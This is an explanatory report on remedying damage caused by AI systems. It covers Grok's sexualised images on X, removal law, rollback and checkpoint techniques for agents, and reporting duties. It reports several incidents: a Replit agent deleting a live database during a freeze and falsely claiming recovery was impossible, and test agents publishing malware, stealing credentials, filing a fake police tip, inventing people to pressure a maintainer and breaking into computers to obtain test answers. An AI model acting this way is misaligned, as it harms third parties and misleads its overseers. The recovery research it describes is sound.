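In December 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began producing fake sexual images faster than any notice procedure could handle. X users can call on Grok by mentioning it in a reply, and it answers publicly in the same thread. That month xAI added image editing. Users asked Grok to undress people in photos or put them in revealing clothes, and it posted the results.

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) describes how somebody committing this kind of abuse used to have to obtain a suitable tool, find a photo, generate the fake in private and then post it. On X, a user only had to post one public reply to Grok.

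There are two main estimates of how many sexualised images Grok posted. A review by The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that at least 41% of Grok's image posts over nine days, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, included men and children and estimated 65%, or about 3 million images in 11 days. It used AI to help classify a sample of 20,000 images, counted 12,995 as sexualised and applied that share to an estimated total of 4.6 million, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

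With a random sample that large, chance would shift the 65% by less than one percentage point. The definition of "sexualised" and the AI's classification errors affect the figure much more. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* points out that CCDH also didn't examine the original photos or the users' requests, or determine whether anybody had consented. So the 3 million isn't a count of non-consensual pictures of real people, though it probably includes a great many.

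X limited the image feature to paying users on January 8–9, 2026, and added technical blocks on January 14. The separate Grok app reportedly still undressed people in images after that, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

The restrictions didn't end the abuse on X either. Fontana and colleagues collected about 2 million public Grok conversations between February 19 and March 27. They examined the 50,041 in which Grok had made an image they could still retrieve. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these, and a human reviewer confirmed that in 1,526 a user had asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had complied. That is 3.05% of the conversations examined, or 2.94% without the 57 cases in which users presented themselves as the person shown.

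The 65% and 3% figures measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show how much the situation improved. CCDH counted every sexualised image, while Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests about real people. The 3% figure may also be slightly low, because they had to leave out 1,436 conversations whose images were no longer available, some perhaps because X had removed them. If all of those conversations had been abusive, the share would have been 5.8%.

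Much less is known about how many of the January images X removed. Particle.news reports that CCDH found 29% of the sexualised images of minors in its sample still up after the restrictions. CCDH's estimate of about 23,000 such images in total implies that the sample contained only about 100, so the percentage is rough.

Notices were poorly suited to this case because each victim would have had to discover the picture, find the form and wait, and the Take It Down Act didn't require X to respond until May. X didn't need notices, because Grok's own account had posted the images. Even Fontana and colleagues, working from outside the company, could separate Grok's images from users' uploads using data from X's website. X could have run a classifier over everything Grok had posted, hidden whatever it flagged, and restored the mistakes later. Of the conversations the researchers' classifier flagged,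 42% didn't meet their criteria. That error rate would be worrying if X were deleting users' own writing, but it is much easier to accept when a company is temporarily hiding its own chatbot's pictures.

Suspending a few accounts would also have helped by reducing the number of new pictures that victims had to report, though it wouldn't have removed existing ones. In the study, 170 users who made repeated requests were responsible for 56% of the confirmed cases, and the nine most active for 20%.

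Even now, the Act would probably not cover many of the images. Its definition of an intimate image comes from an earlier federal law and requires nudity or sexual conduct. In the study, 54% of the confirmed cases involved a change into a sexualised outfit, such as a bunny suit or a bikini, and 42% involved removing clothes or exposing more skin. The two groups overlap, and the second includes requests as limited as unbuttoning a shirt. A woman may have a valid removal request if Grok put her in a transparent dress, but probably not if it put her in a bikini.

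Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had begun investigations by late January, according to The New York Times, and the European Commission opened a formal one under the Digital Services Act. To prevent such images from being made, Minnesota banned "nudification" technology, and in July 2026 xAI sued to block the law. Masnick (2026), in *nudify*, condemns the apps but argues that the ban is unconstitutionally broad.

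### False notices and over-removal

The main objection to the Take It Down Act is that it gives platforms a reason to remove almost anything people report. A platform that wrongly leaves an image up can face a penalty of $53,088, but the Act protects it from legal claims if it wrongly takes one down in good faith. In CyberScoop's *Here's how the FTC plans to enforce the Take It Down Act*, Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, says any lawyer would advise removing a doubtful post at that price. Suppose a platform thinks a request has only a 2% chance of being valid. If the FTC fined every violation, leaving the image up would still cost more than $1,000 on average, far more than a single post is worth to the platform.

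People could exploit the Act by filing false removal requests. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which runs a US helpline for victims of image abuse, warns that the Act has no safeguards against false complaints and that people whose lawful posts are removed may have no recourse. US copyright law is also open to abuse, but it lets the person who posted the material contest a notice and sue if it was knowingly false. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, told Indicator that she worries about requests aimed at trans people, political speech, and sex workers who have consented to their pictures. She also expects the government to be more lenient with companies close to it.

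The main argument for the law is speed. Li and colleagues cite research that online content peaks within about 30 hours, so a review that takes a week would end after most viewers had seen the picture. Their experiment on X also shows how voluntary removal can fail. Meta supports the Act and told Indicator that it had been complying for several months before the deadline. Li told Hindi that the Act could fix the failure her team found on X, but that mandatory fast removal risks collateral damage and still leaves victims to search for the pictures, report them and start again when they reappear.

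The objection is more serious for some images than for others. A platform often can't tell whether an adult performer agreed to the publication of a video, and a false request could cost the performer their income. There is seldom a good reason to keep an obvious AI fake of a private individual up while somebody checks. Giving the person who posted an image a right of appeal would address much of the problem without slowing the first removal. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires platforms to give reasons for removing a post, and larger ones to offer an internal appeal.

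### Harmful posts without a deadline

Most harmful AI output is not sexual, so the 48-hour rule doesn't apply to it. Examples include the false accusation against Weil, invented quotations, fake reviews and dangerous medical advice. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Weil might be able to sue the retailer, but he usually couldn't sue a platform for leaving up someone else's repost.

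He has a better chance in the EU, where he can report the accusation as illegal if national law treats it as defamation. The platform then has to decide carefully, and it can lose its protection from liability if it knowingly leaves an illegal post up. But the moderator still has to decide whether the accusation is false, and much false or harmful material breaks no law anywhere.

Other countries are also focusing on intimate images. Britain is adopting its own 48-hour deadline, and Britain, South Korea and Australia have gone further than US federal law by making it a crime to create such images without consent, according to Harlan and colleagues.

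The retailer therefore has to rely mostly on the platforms' own rules, such as those against harassment or deceptive AI media, to get reposts of the handcuffs picture removed. It can also write to the accounts that reposted the accusation. Some of those people believed it when they shared it and may delete it once the company that published it tells them it was false.

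## Undoing an agent's actions inside systems its operator controls

The furniture retailer can correct Jonas Weil's account record on its own, although it can't make strangers delete their reposts. Undoing a whole session is harder than correcting one record, because an agent may take dozens of steps, and later ones often depend on earlier ones. Staff have to decide which steps to undo, in what order, and what to do about those that can't be exactly reversed.

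### Four classes of action

Zhai and colleagues sort everything an agent can do into four classes, according to what undoing it would take:

- An action with no lasting effect changes nothing outside the agent. Reading a file is an example.
- A reversible action has an exact inverse, as deleting a file cancels creating it.
- A compensable action has no exact inverse, but a further action can lead to an acceptable result. Cancelling a ticket for a fee is an example.
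- An irreversible action has no compensation, or only one that costs too much. Deleting the only copy of some data is an example.

| What the retailer's agent did | Class | How staff undo it | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read Weil's refund request | No lasting effect | Nothing to undo | Nothing |
| Changed the record to "blocked for fraud" | Reversible | Write back "active" | Nothing, if nobody acted on the block |
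| Published the accusation | Compensable | Delete the post and publish a correction | Reposts, screenshots and memories |
| Sent 40 emails | Compensable | Send 40 corrections | The original emails |

Whether an action can be undone depends partly on what the operator set up beforehand. If the agent deletes Weil's refund request, the retailer can restore it only if it has a backup. If the mail server holds each email for ten minutes before sending it, the operator can cancel an email during that time.

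Zhai and colleagues prove that once an agent has taken a compensable action that conflicts with what the user wants, no algorithm can avoid the cost of compensating for it. The proof follows almost directly from the definitions. In practice, a better model may make fewer mistakes, but it can't make a sent email easier to take back. To reduce that cost, the operator has to change the agent's tools, for example by adding a cancel function, or move the irreversible steps to the end of the task.

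Zhai and colleagues also propose measuring how adaptable a task is by the share of available tools whose actions have no lasting effect or can be reversed. If six of an agent's eight tools qualify, the share is 0.75. They infer that at least a quarter of the agent's steps will then be hard or impossible to undo. That holds only if the agent uses all its tools about equally often. The retailer's agent, for example, used its one email tool 40 times.

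### Compensating in reverse order

Database engineers worked on a similar problem in the 1980s, when long transactions tied up data and delayed shorter ones. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, called a saga. The database system guarantees that either all the steps succeed or it runs compensating transactions to make up for the steps already done.

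Suppose the retailer's agent arranges a replacement for a broken sofa:

| Step | Action | Compensating action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reserve a sofa in the warehouse | Release the sofa |
| 2 | Charge the customer the price difference | Refund it |
| 3 | Book a delivery van | Cancel the van |

If the agent picked the wrong customer, the software undoes the steps in reverse order. It cancels the van, refunds the money and then releases the sofa. If it released the sofa first, somebody else could buy it while the van was still due to collect it.

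Compensating actions can fail too. A bank may reject the refund because the customer has closed the account. The software then needs to show a person which steps it has undone and which are still in effect.

When only part of a session is wrong, the operator has to decide how far back to go. Zhai and colleagues propose returning to the point just before the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the corrected instructions, and keeping everything before it.

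They tested this rule on simulated tasks such as planning an event or arranging travel, with 144 runs per method. Partway through, the user changed the instructions to contradict something the agent had already done. A separate model scored the results from 1 to 5. The rule scored 3.07 on average and starting again scored 3.17, a difference that could be due to chance. But the rule discarded less than one completed step per run, compared with about 11 for starting again. Agents that took in the new instructions without undoing anything scored 2.78, so undoing helped only modestly.

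The rule can leave reversible actions in place because they don't affect how far back the rollback goes. If the retailer's agent had blocked Weil's account before publishing the post, the rollback would return only to the moment before the post, and the block would stay unless the agent's new plan happened to remove it. Staff should check the easily reversible changes as well.

### What a checkpoint has to restore

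An operator can undo many actions at once by restoring the system to a checkpoint, a saved copy of its state at one moment. A complete checkpoint for an agent covers the files the agent works on, the databases it changes, and its memory, which includes the conversation so far, its plan and the results its tools returned.

Many checkpoints cover less than that. LangGraph, a framework for building agents, divides an agent's work into rounds and can save the agent's state after each one. *Safe to Resume?* (2026), which examines 12 checkpointing systems, explains that after a restore, LangGraph keeps the work from before the checkpoint and reruns the later steps, including tool calls.

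Restoring only part of the state can cause new mistakes:

| What staff restore | What they leave as it is | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's memory | Files and databases | The agent repeats changes it no longer remembers making |
| Files and databases | The agent's memory | The agent still has a note that Weil is a fraudster and blocks him again |
| All three | Emails, posts and payments | The retailer's own systems agree, but the agent sends the emails again |

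*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how restoring an agent from a checkpoint can lead to double payments. A user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. The agent makes up a reference number, sends the money and then crashes. The framework restores a checkpoint from before the transfer, so the agent has no record of the payment and sends the money again.

Banks normally protect against this by ignoring a second request with the same reference number. This works for ordinary programs because they repeat the saved request exactly. A language model writes a new request with a new number, so the bank treats it as a separate payment and Bob gets $1,000. Setting the model's randomness to zero doesn't reliably help, since small rounding differences in the hardware can still change its output.

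In a test with a simulated bank, restoring a checkpoint from just before the payment produced a duplicate payment in all ten trials, compared with none in ten trials without a restore. The researchers chose the worst moment for the restore, so the test doesn't measure how often this situation arises. They also found reports of related problems in 12 agent frameworks. Users of one framework, CrewAI, reported repeated emails, and users of the automation tool n8n reported repeated charges.

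Zheng and colleagues propose logging every irreversible action somewhere a restore doesn't affect. After a restore, software compares each new tool call with the log. If the agent tries to make the same payment again, the software returns the saved result without paying again. If the recipient has changed, it blocks the call until somebody confirms that the payment is new. They haven't built the system. It would rely on a second language model to decide whether two requests mean the same thing, and that model could make mistakes.

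For refunds, the retailer could use a simpler method in which ordinary code, not the model, builds the reference number from the order number and the word "refund". A payment company that checks for duplicate reference numbers would then refuse to refund the same order twice, however the agent phrased its request. Staff would need a way to approve the occasional legitimate second refund.

Sometimes the operator doesn't know whether an action happened. *UndoBench* (2026), a set of 36 workflows and 36 faults for testing how agents recover, gives the example of a payment that goes through but whose confirmation is lost. The agent sees only an error. If it tries again, it may charge the customer twice, and if it gives up, the customer may have paid for nothing. It should first ask the payment company whether the payment went through. A useful log records when each action starts and when it finishes,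 so that staff can find actions that started but have no recorded result.

Restoring an agent's memory can also bring back a one-time approval that the agent has already used. In a small test by Zheng and colleagues, a server that kept its own list of used approvals rejected every attempt to reuse one.

### How well recovery systems work

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, built a system that restores an agent's files and memory together. It saves matching copies of both each time the model makes a decision. When an agent gets stuck, recovery takes four steps:

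1. The agent reads a list of earlier checkpoints and picks one.
2. It writes a note about what it tried and what went wrong.
3. The software restores the files and the conversation to that checkpoint.
4. The software adds the note to the restored conversation, and the agent continues.

In one test, an agent had to repair an astronomy program without changing six deliberately broken test files. It ran a tool with the wrong setting and overwrote all six. An agent that carried on made new broken files, but they didn't match the originals. An agent that started from scratch got the originals back but lost its finished repairs, and it failed in all 26 attempts. An agent using AgentRewind returned to the point before the mistake, kept its repairs and completed the task.

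The main experiment used 82 long software tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The researchers also removed one part of the system at a time to see how much each contributed:

| Method | Tasks completed, out of 82 |
|---|---|
| Carry on without rewinding | 51 |
| Full AgentRewind | 72 |
| Without restoring the files | 36 |
| Without restoring the conversation | 54 |
| Without the note | 42 |

Restoring the conversation but not the files was worse than not rewinding at all, probably because the agent then worked from a description that no longer matched the files. Leaving out the note also did more harm than good, presumably because the agent repeated its mistakes.

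The gain was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that the team had not designed, where the success rate rose from 78.7% to 83.1%. Recovery is also far from certain once an agent has failed repeatedly. AgentRewind rescued 30% of 50 such runs, compared with 8% when the agent simply carried on.

AgentRewind has two limits that matter for the retailer. In the main experiment, an automatic checker reported which requirement the agent had failed, but an agent that has wrongly accused a customer gets no such signal. AgentRewind also restores only the files in one folder, so it can't undo network requests or changes in outside services. If the agent sent emails after the chosen checkpoint, it might send them again when it redid the work.

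An operator needs compensating actions for such effects. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) adapts the saga idea for agents, which usually choose their steps as they go. Software between the agent and its tools logs every call. It pairs each tool with one that compensates for it, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight", and takes details such as the booking number from the log. The pairs come from the developer or the tool's description, or from a language model if neither provides them. When a call fails, RAC retries it, then looks for an alternative. If neither works, it compensates for the completed steps in reverse order.

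In one test, agents had to book flights for three people, but the third booking was certain to fail, so they needed to cancel the first two. RAC succeeded in two of three runs. SagaLLM, an older system that plans the whole task in advance, succeeded in one. A standard LangGraph agent failed all three, even with instructions on how to recover. When the researchers switched to the more capable GPT-5.4, every system, including RAC, failed every run. Three runs are too few to rank the systems, but the result suggests that a more capable model doesn't guarantee better recovery.

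RAC did better in a larger simulation of customer service, succeeding in 97% of airline tasks and 100% of retail tasks, compared with 82% and 90% for the standard agent. SagaLLM did about as well, with 97% and 98%. Handing a problem to a person without leaving unwanted effects also counted as success.

Recovery software can also do too much. In a separate run without the usual limits, SagaLLM revised its plan ten times and performed about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it gave up. If each compensation had sent a customer an apology, the recovery would have caused a bigger incident than the original fault.

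RAC's main weakness is that it treats a tool with no known compensating action as harmless. That is sensible for a tool that prints text, which doesn't need to be undone. But deleting the only copy of a file has no compensating action either, so RAC would skip it during a rollback. Operators should have such tools flagged for a person to review.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes STRATUS, which divides the work differently. STRATUS makes repairs in short transactions, which limit how much a bad repair can change, and saves a checkpoint for each. A dedicated undo agent keeps a stack of the actions taken, and STRATUS keeps or reverses each transaction according to a score for how severe the problem is. But the decision depends on the quality of that score, and a score based on technical faults would not reveal a false fraud flag, because the flag doesn't crash a server or slow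 a website.

Recovery systems are still uncommon in research. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) reviewed 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions in *Always-On Agents*, and only 27 (6%) included any way to roll something back. That count combines restoring the agent's own memory, compensating for half-finished tasks and reversing effects on the outside world. Reversing outside effects is rarer still. None of the works reported how often recovery succeeded after the stored information had become corrupted, or what resources it required. The survey is not exhaustive, and because its searches targeted work on rollback and oversight, the true share may be even lower.

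A restore may also fail to fix the underlying problem. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 35, restoring the agents' own state to just before the mistake would have been enough. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agents would have followed again. For example, if the retailer has instructed its agent to treat two refund requests in a month as fraud, a restored agent may accuse Weil again.

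The mistakes also typically occurred about a fifth of the way through a run and usually became visible much later, so the newest checkpoint may already contain the mistake. These figures are only a rough guide for agents like the retailer's, because a language model did the analysis and most of the runs were attempts to answer questions rather than carry out business tasks.

An example in the same paper shows that the leftover damage can be small and easy for staff to miss. An agent needed to use a company's chat system to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a file was. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited for 81 turns. Restoring the agent's memory would have ended the wait but left the account with the wrong name.

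### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from the software company Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze, during which the agent was supposed to change nothing.

Lemkin asked about getting the data back. According to his posts, which LatestLY reproduced, the agent replied that Replit's rollback function didn't cover databases and that it had destroyed every version. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

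The agent's confident answer was wrong. Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, already said that a rollback included database changes. NDTV reported that the company's chief executive, Amjad Masad, also said Replit had backups that users could restore with one click. A user who believed the agent's answer might have spent weeks rebuilding the data by hand. Lemkin told Fortune that he had since learned to challenge such answers.

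Operators should not rely on the agent that caused the damage to say whether it can be repaired. They should check the documentation, ask the company that hosts the database, and try restoring the data to a separate copy. Before rolling back, they should save the agent's conversation, because a rollback like Replit's reverts the conversation as well as the data.

Masad promised a refund and an investigation, and announced several changes. Replit began automatically separating test databases from live ones, worked on its rollback function, and started building a mode in which the agent can only plan and chat. Separating the databases is probably the most important change, because it works even when an agent ignores its instructions, as this one did during the freeze.

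### Preparing to undo things

An agent that can delete a database may also be able to delete its backups. The retailer should keep backups under a separate account whose password the agent never has, and staff should practise restoring them.

They also need to know how much a restore would discard. Suppose the retailer backs up its database at 2 a.m., the agent corrupts it at 3 p.m. and staff notice at 5 p.m. Restoring the backup would lose 15 hours of orders. Many databases also keep a log of every change, which staff can replay to just before the mistake, so that they lose only two hours of orders. If only Weil's record is wrong, they can restore the backup to a separate database and copy that record into the live one, without losing any orders.

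The log of the agent's emails, posts and payments needs the same protection as the backups, so that neither the agent nor a restore can erase it.

Delaying irreversible steps can make compensation unnecessary. If the mail server holds the agent's messages for 15 minutes and alerts staff when it receives more than ten similar ones, an employee can delete all 40 before anyone reads them. The delay is useless if nobody checks the messages in that time, and it would annoy customers if it applied to every reply. The retailer could limit it to unusual cases, such as messages about one customer sent to others, public posts that name a person, and large refunds.

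Software can also check whether an action is reversible before the agent takes it. POLAR, the system by Kang and colleagues, looks for a sequence of steps that would undo a proposed action, gives each step a score from 0 to 1, and uses the lowest:

score = min(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

POLAR scores each step by how fully it can be undone and blocks anything that scores below 0.80. A step with an exact inverse scores close to 1. A compensable step scores lower, depending on what can't be recovered, such as a cancellation fee. An irreversible step or an external side effect scores 0. If one step scores 0.95 and another scores 0.67 because of a fee, the overall score is 0.67, so POLAR would block them.

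Kang and colleagues tested six models in three kinds of customer service, and average task scores improved with the checks in only eight of the 18 combinations. A small model handling airline requests rose from 0.35 to 0.46, while a larger one handling retail requests fell from 0.46 to 0.21. These scores measure how well the agents did their tasks, not how much harm the checks prevented. But they suggest that refusing every action that is hard to undo is too strict, because customers often have good reasons to ask for one. At the retailer, such a rule would probably stop the agent from emailing anybody. Holding unusual messages for a person to check would let it keep answering ordinary complaints.

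## Repairing damage on other people's systems

Restoring a backup doesn't repair damage in somebody else's system. Suppose the furniture retailer's agent had also reported Jonas Weil to a fraud register that other shops check before they accept an order. The retailer could restore its own record of Weil in a minute, but only the register's staff could delete the fraud entry. Until they did, other shops might reject his orders.

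The retailer can take five steps:

1. **Notify the register.** The notice should explain what the agent did and when, and give the name of someone who can answer questions.
2. **Supply technical indicators.** These are details that help the register's staff find every trace in their own records, such as the entry's reference number and the exact time. After a break-in, they would include the network addresses the agent used and the hashes of any files it left behind.
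3. **Ask for removal.** The request should cover the entry and anything else the agent created, such as accounts or messages.
4. **Help replace exposed credentials.** If the agent saw any passwords or access keys, the retailer should list them so that their owner can cancel them and issue new ones.
5. **Confirm the result.** The retailer should ask whether the entry is gone and which shops have already seen it, since they may have kept copies.

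If an agent has broken into a system, the agent's operator shouldn't go back in to clean up, even if the access still works. That would be a second intrusion, and it could overwrite records that the system's owner needs.

### A malicious package on PyPI

During a security test in 2026, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. Anthropic described the effects in July and added details in September.

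| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Day of the upload | The package is public for about an hour, and 15 real systems run it. PyPI's security systems then remove it automatically. |
| July 23 | Anthropic begins searching its transcripts and stops its cybersecurity tests. |
| July 24 | It has identified this incident and two other break-ins. |
| July 27 | It notifies the three affected organisations, one for each incident, and manages to reach two. Neither had noticed anything. |
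| July 30 | It publishes its first report and is still trying to reach the third organisation. |
| September 9 | It reports that it has notified all affected parties. |

PyPI acted quickly, but 15 systems in an hour is an average of one every four minutes. Even if Anthropic had noticed the upload within half an hour, a removal request would probably have come too late for several of them.

Removing the package prevented new installations but couldn't recover what the package had already taken. One of the 15 systems was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. Claude obtained the company's credentials through the scanner and, as Anthropic reported in September, used them to get into a database.

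A stolen password keeps working after the software that stole it is removed. The company has to cancel every credential the scanner could reach, because it can't be sure which ones the package copied. It then has to check what anyone did with those credentials before it cancelled them, and look for new accounts or keys, which an intruder could use to return after the passwords change. Anthropic can make this much faster by telling the company which credentials appear in its transcript and what Claude used them for.

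Anthropic also gave PyPI technical indicators, even though the package, which Claude had published in three versions, was already gone. Such indicators can help a registry check whether it has removed everything connected with an attack.

It's less clear what happened to the other 14 systems. The July report counts the security company among the three affected organisations but doesn't mention notifying the owners of the others. They may be among the "affected parties" that Anthropic had notified by September. Finding them could be difficult, because a network address often doesn't show who owns a computer. An operator who can't identify the owners can publish the package's name, version numbers and the hour it was available, so that owners can check their installation records.

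In another break-in, which Anthropic considered the most serious in its July report, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a company's database, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Replacing passwords would not have been enough to repair this damage. Only the company can restore the records, but the transcript can show which ones are missing. If the company has no backup, the downloaded data might include the only surviving copy, so an operator should ask the owner before deleting anything an agent took.

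The operator's own logs are also a problem, because they may now contain other people's passwords and personal data. The personal data can still cause harm after the owner has replaced the passwords, so the operator should agree with the owner on when to delete it.

Anthropic hasn't explained why it couldn't reach the third organisation at first. One general difficulty is that an honest notice looks a lot like a scam, because a stranger is telling you that an AI system has broken into your company and that you should change your passwords at once. An operator can make the notice more credible by sending it to the organisation's published security contact or through a national cybersecurity agency, and by never asking the recipient to click a link or reveal a password.

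### A false tip and 20 visa applications

In the Philadelphia case, the only thing to repair was a false statement in a police database. The timeline is mostly one of delay:

- **July 18:** Claude Haiku 4.5 submits a tip about an unsolved murder through a public police website.
- **September 28, day 72:** Anthropic discovers the submission and shuts down the automated test that produced it.
- **October 7, day 81:** Anthropic tells the police, who find the tip in their records, already marked as spam.
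- **October 8:** The company and the police meet.
- **October 9:** Anthropic publishes its report, and the police publicly criticise the delay.

In the tip, Claude wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's report at length, adds that Claude left the name and contact fields empty, so the police had nobody to call back.

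The spam filter prevented most of the possible harm. The tip never reached the centre that vets such information, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). If it had, detectives might have spent weeks looking for the person it described, or questioned someone who happened to match. The police would then have had to correct the case file, tell every officer who had used the tip, and perhaps apologise to the person they questioned. Each day of delay in retracting the tip would have added to that work.

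The police said the delay lasted two months and called it "unacceptable". They also said their own safeguards didn't make it less serious for an AI system to pose as a witness. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (2026) quotes them as saying that such cases involve "real victims, grieving families".

Most of the 81 days passed before Anthropic knew about the tip, but nine passed afterwards. It's hard to see why a first notice took that long, since the transcript already contained the date, the website and the text of the tip. The company may have wanted to look for similar cases first. An operator can send a short notice on the first day and a fuller account once it has looked for similar cases.

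Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) report in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that a model Anthropic was testing submitted 20 visa applications through the US State Department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. Anthropic told the department on October 8. Officials said they had processed none of the applications and that nobody had compromised the department's systems.

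As with the tip, the repair is to find the false records and mark them as invalid. The notice should list every submission, because an agency that receives real applications all day can't easily pick out 20 false ones. If an agent used a real person's name, the agency also needs to make sure the false application doesn't count against that person later.

The other intrusions in Anthropic's October report need different repairs. Claude ran commands on a university's server, and the university needs to know which commands Claude ran and where the flaw is so that it can fix the flaw before an attacker finds it. Claude Mythos 5 got data from a state agency without paying the fee, so the operator could pay the fee and explain to the agency how the model avoided it.

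Anthropic says that these cases had minimal real-world impact and that it notified each government agency involved. It didn't name most of the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The second reason is a good one while a flaw is still unfixed. But people whose data is in one of those systems can't tell from the public report that it concerns them, so they depend on the organisation to tell them.

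### People who met the agent under a false name

An agent can also leave people unaware that they have been dealing with a machine. This happened when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested several models' hacking skills in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

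In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The agent also sent messages and files, some of them harmful, to other people.

The activity began on July 25, and AISI's security staff noticed it on July 28. They stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, authorities including the National Cyber Security Centre received a briefing the same day. AISI then worked with GitHub, which hosts the project, to remove what the agent had left there and notify the users it had interacted with, and also contacted other affected parties. AISI had told GitHub before publishing its report, which Anthropic's assessment dates to August 4.

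GitHub's help mattered for two reasons. AISI could see the account names of the people the agent had approached, but a platform can usually contact the person behind an account. A message from GitHub is also easier to trust, because someone who has just heard from several invented people has good reason to ignore another stranger claiming to be from a government institute.

The maintainer needs to learn from such a notice that everyone arguing for the code was the same agent, since their apparent agreement was part of the deception. Anyone who received a file needs to know which file it was and what it would have done. One member of the public suspected the code and opened it in an isolated environment, but others may not be so careful.

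The leftover material was also dangerous because other agents could use it. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with agents working on the same task, and included instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. Removing such material is therefore part of stopping the incident, and once staff have saved a copy, they shouldn't wait for the investigation to finish before removing it.

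AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but such a finding depends partly on hearing back from the people involved. Someone who opened a harmful file may not know it or may not reply.

The owners of computers that an agent merely passes through are even easier to overlook. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that an OpenAI agent broke into multiple outside computers over five days to reach Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to a test. METR later found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. As the target, Hugging Face got the attention, but the owners of the other computers also need to know what the agents did there and whether they left anything running. These owners may have less reason to look, because the agents weren't after anything of theirs.

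After a break-in at a platform like Hugging Face, staff also have to check whether the intruder changed any models or datasets that other people download. They can compute a cryptographic hash of each file and compare it with one recorded before the break-in and stored where the intruder couldn't reach it. If a file has changed, the platform has to restore the original and warn everyone who downloaded the altered version.

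### Reporting deadlines and the duty to tell victims

Two US state laws set deadlines for reporting serious AI incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours from January 1, 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Both periods start when the developer learns of the incident.

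The next table compares them with the time taken to notify affected parties in the 2026 cases. The comparison is only a rough guide, since the laws cover reports to the state rather than notices to affected parties.

| Incident | From the action to its discovery | From discovery to notice | Within 72 hours? | Within 15 days? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious package | Less than four months | 3 days | Borderline | Yes |
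| Break-in of January 2026 | At least six months | 39 days at most | Unclear | Unclear |
| False police tip | 72 days | 9 days | No | Yes |
| Visa applications | Weeks to about five months | Roughly one to two weeks | No | Probably |
| UK test | 3 days | 7 days at most | Unclear | Yes |

Anthropic would have met California's deadline in the case of the police tip, even though the police heard about it 81 days late. Nearly 90% of that delay came before the discovery, when neither law's deadline period would have started, so a shorter deadline would do little to reduce it. Regular searches of the transcripts would help much more.

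The California and New York deadlines both require developers to report to the state, not to victims. In California, the reports go to the Office of Emergency Services. California also has a separate 24-hour rule for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but it requires developers to tell an authority, such as the police, rather than the people at risk.

Most of these incidents probably wouldn't have to be reported anyway. California's definition of a critical safety incident mainly covers death, injury, catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their own developers in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. A tip in a spam folder or a stolen password that opens one company's database wouldn't meet that definition. Both laws apply only to developers of advanced models, so the furniture retailer, which rents one, would have nothing to report.

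The White House has demanded more. On October 9, 2026, the leaders of its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and remedy any harm. They told Anthropic to be fully open with the affected organisations and the public, and to help "any harmed Americans". This is much closer to what victims need than a report to a state office. The task force called the process "not optional", but Curi and colleagues note that its press statement didn't explain how the government would enforce the requirement or what the penalties would be.

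Data protection law comes closest to imposing a binding duty to tell the people affected. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation that suffers a breach of personal data generally has 72 hours from learning of it to inform the regulator. If the risk to the people concerned is high, it must also tell them without undue delay. When an agent breaks into another company's database, this duty falls mainly on that company, which can't notify anyone until it learns of the breach. The two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had noticed nothing, so their customers could have learned of a breach only after Anthropic reported it.

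The duty can also fall on the operator. If Weil lives in the EU, emailing a false accusation about him to 40 other customers would probably count as a breach of his personal data. The retailer would then usually have three days to tell the regulator, and it would probably have to tell Weil as well.

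## Copies that outlive deletion

By the time the furniture retailer tells Jonas Weil what its agent did, some readers will have copied the accusation, and software may have copied it too.

### How copies escape

| Copy | Who holds it | What happens when the retailer deletes the original |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | Anyone who took one | Nothing |
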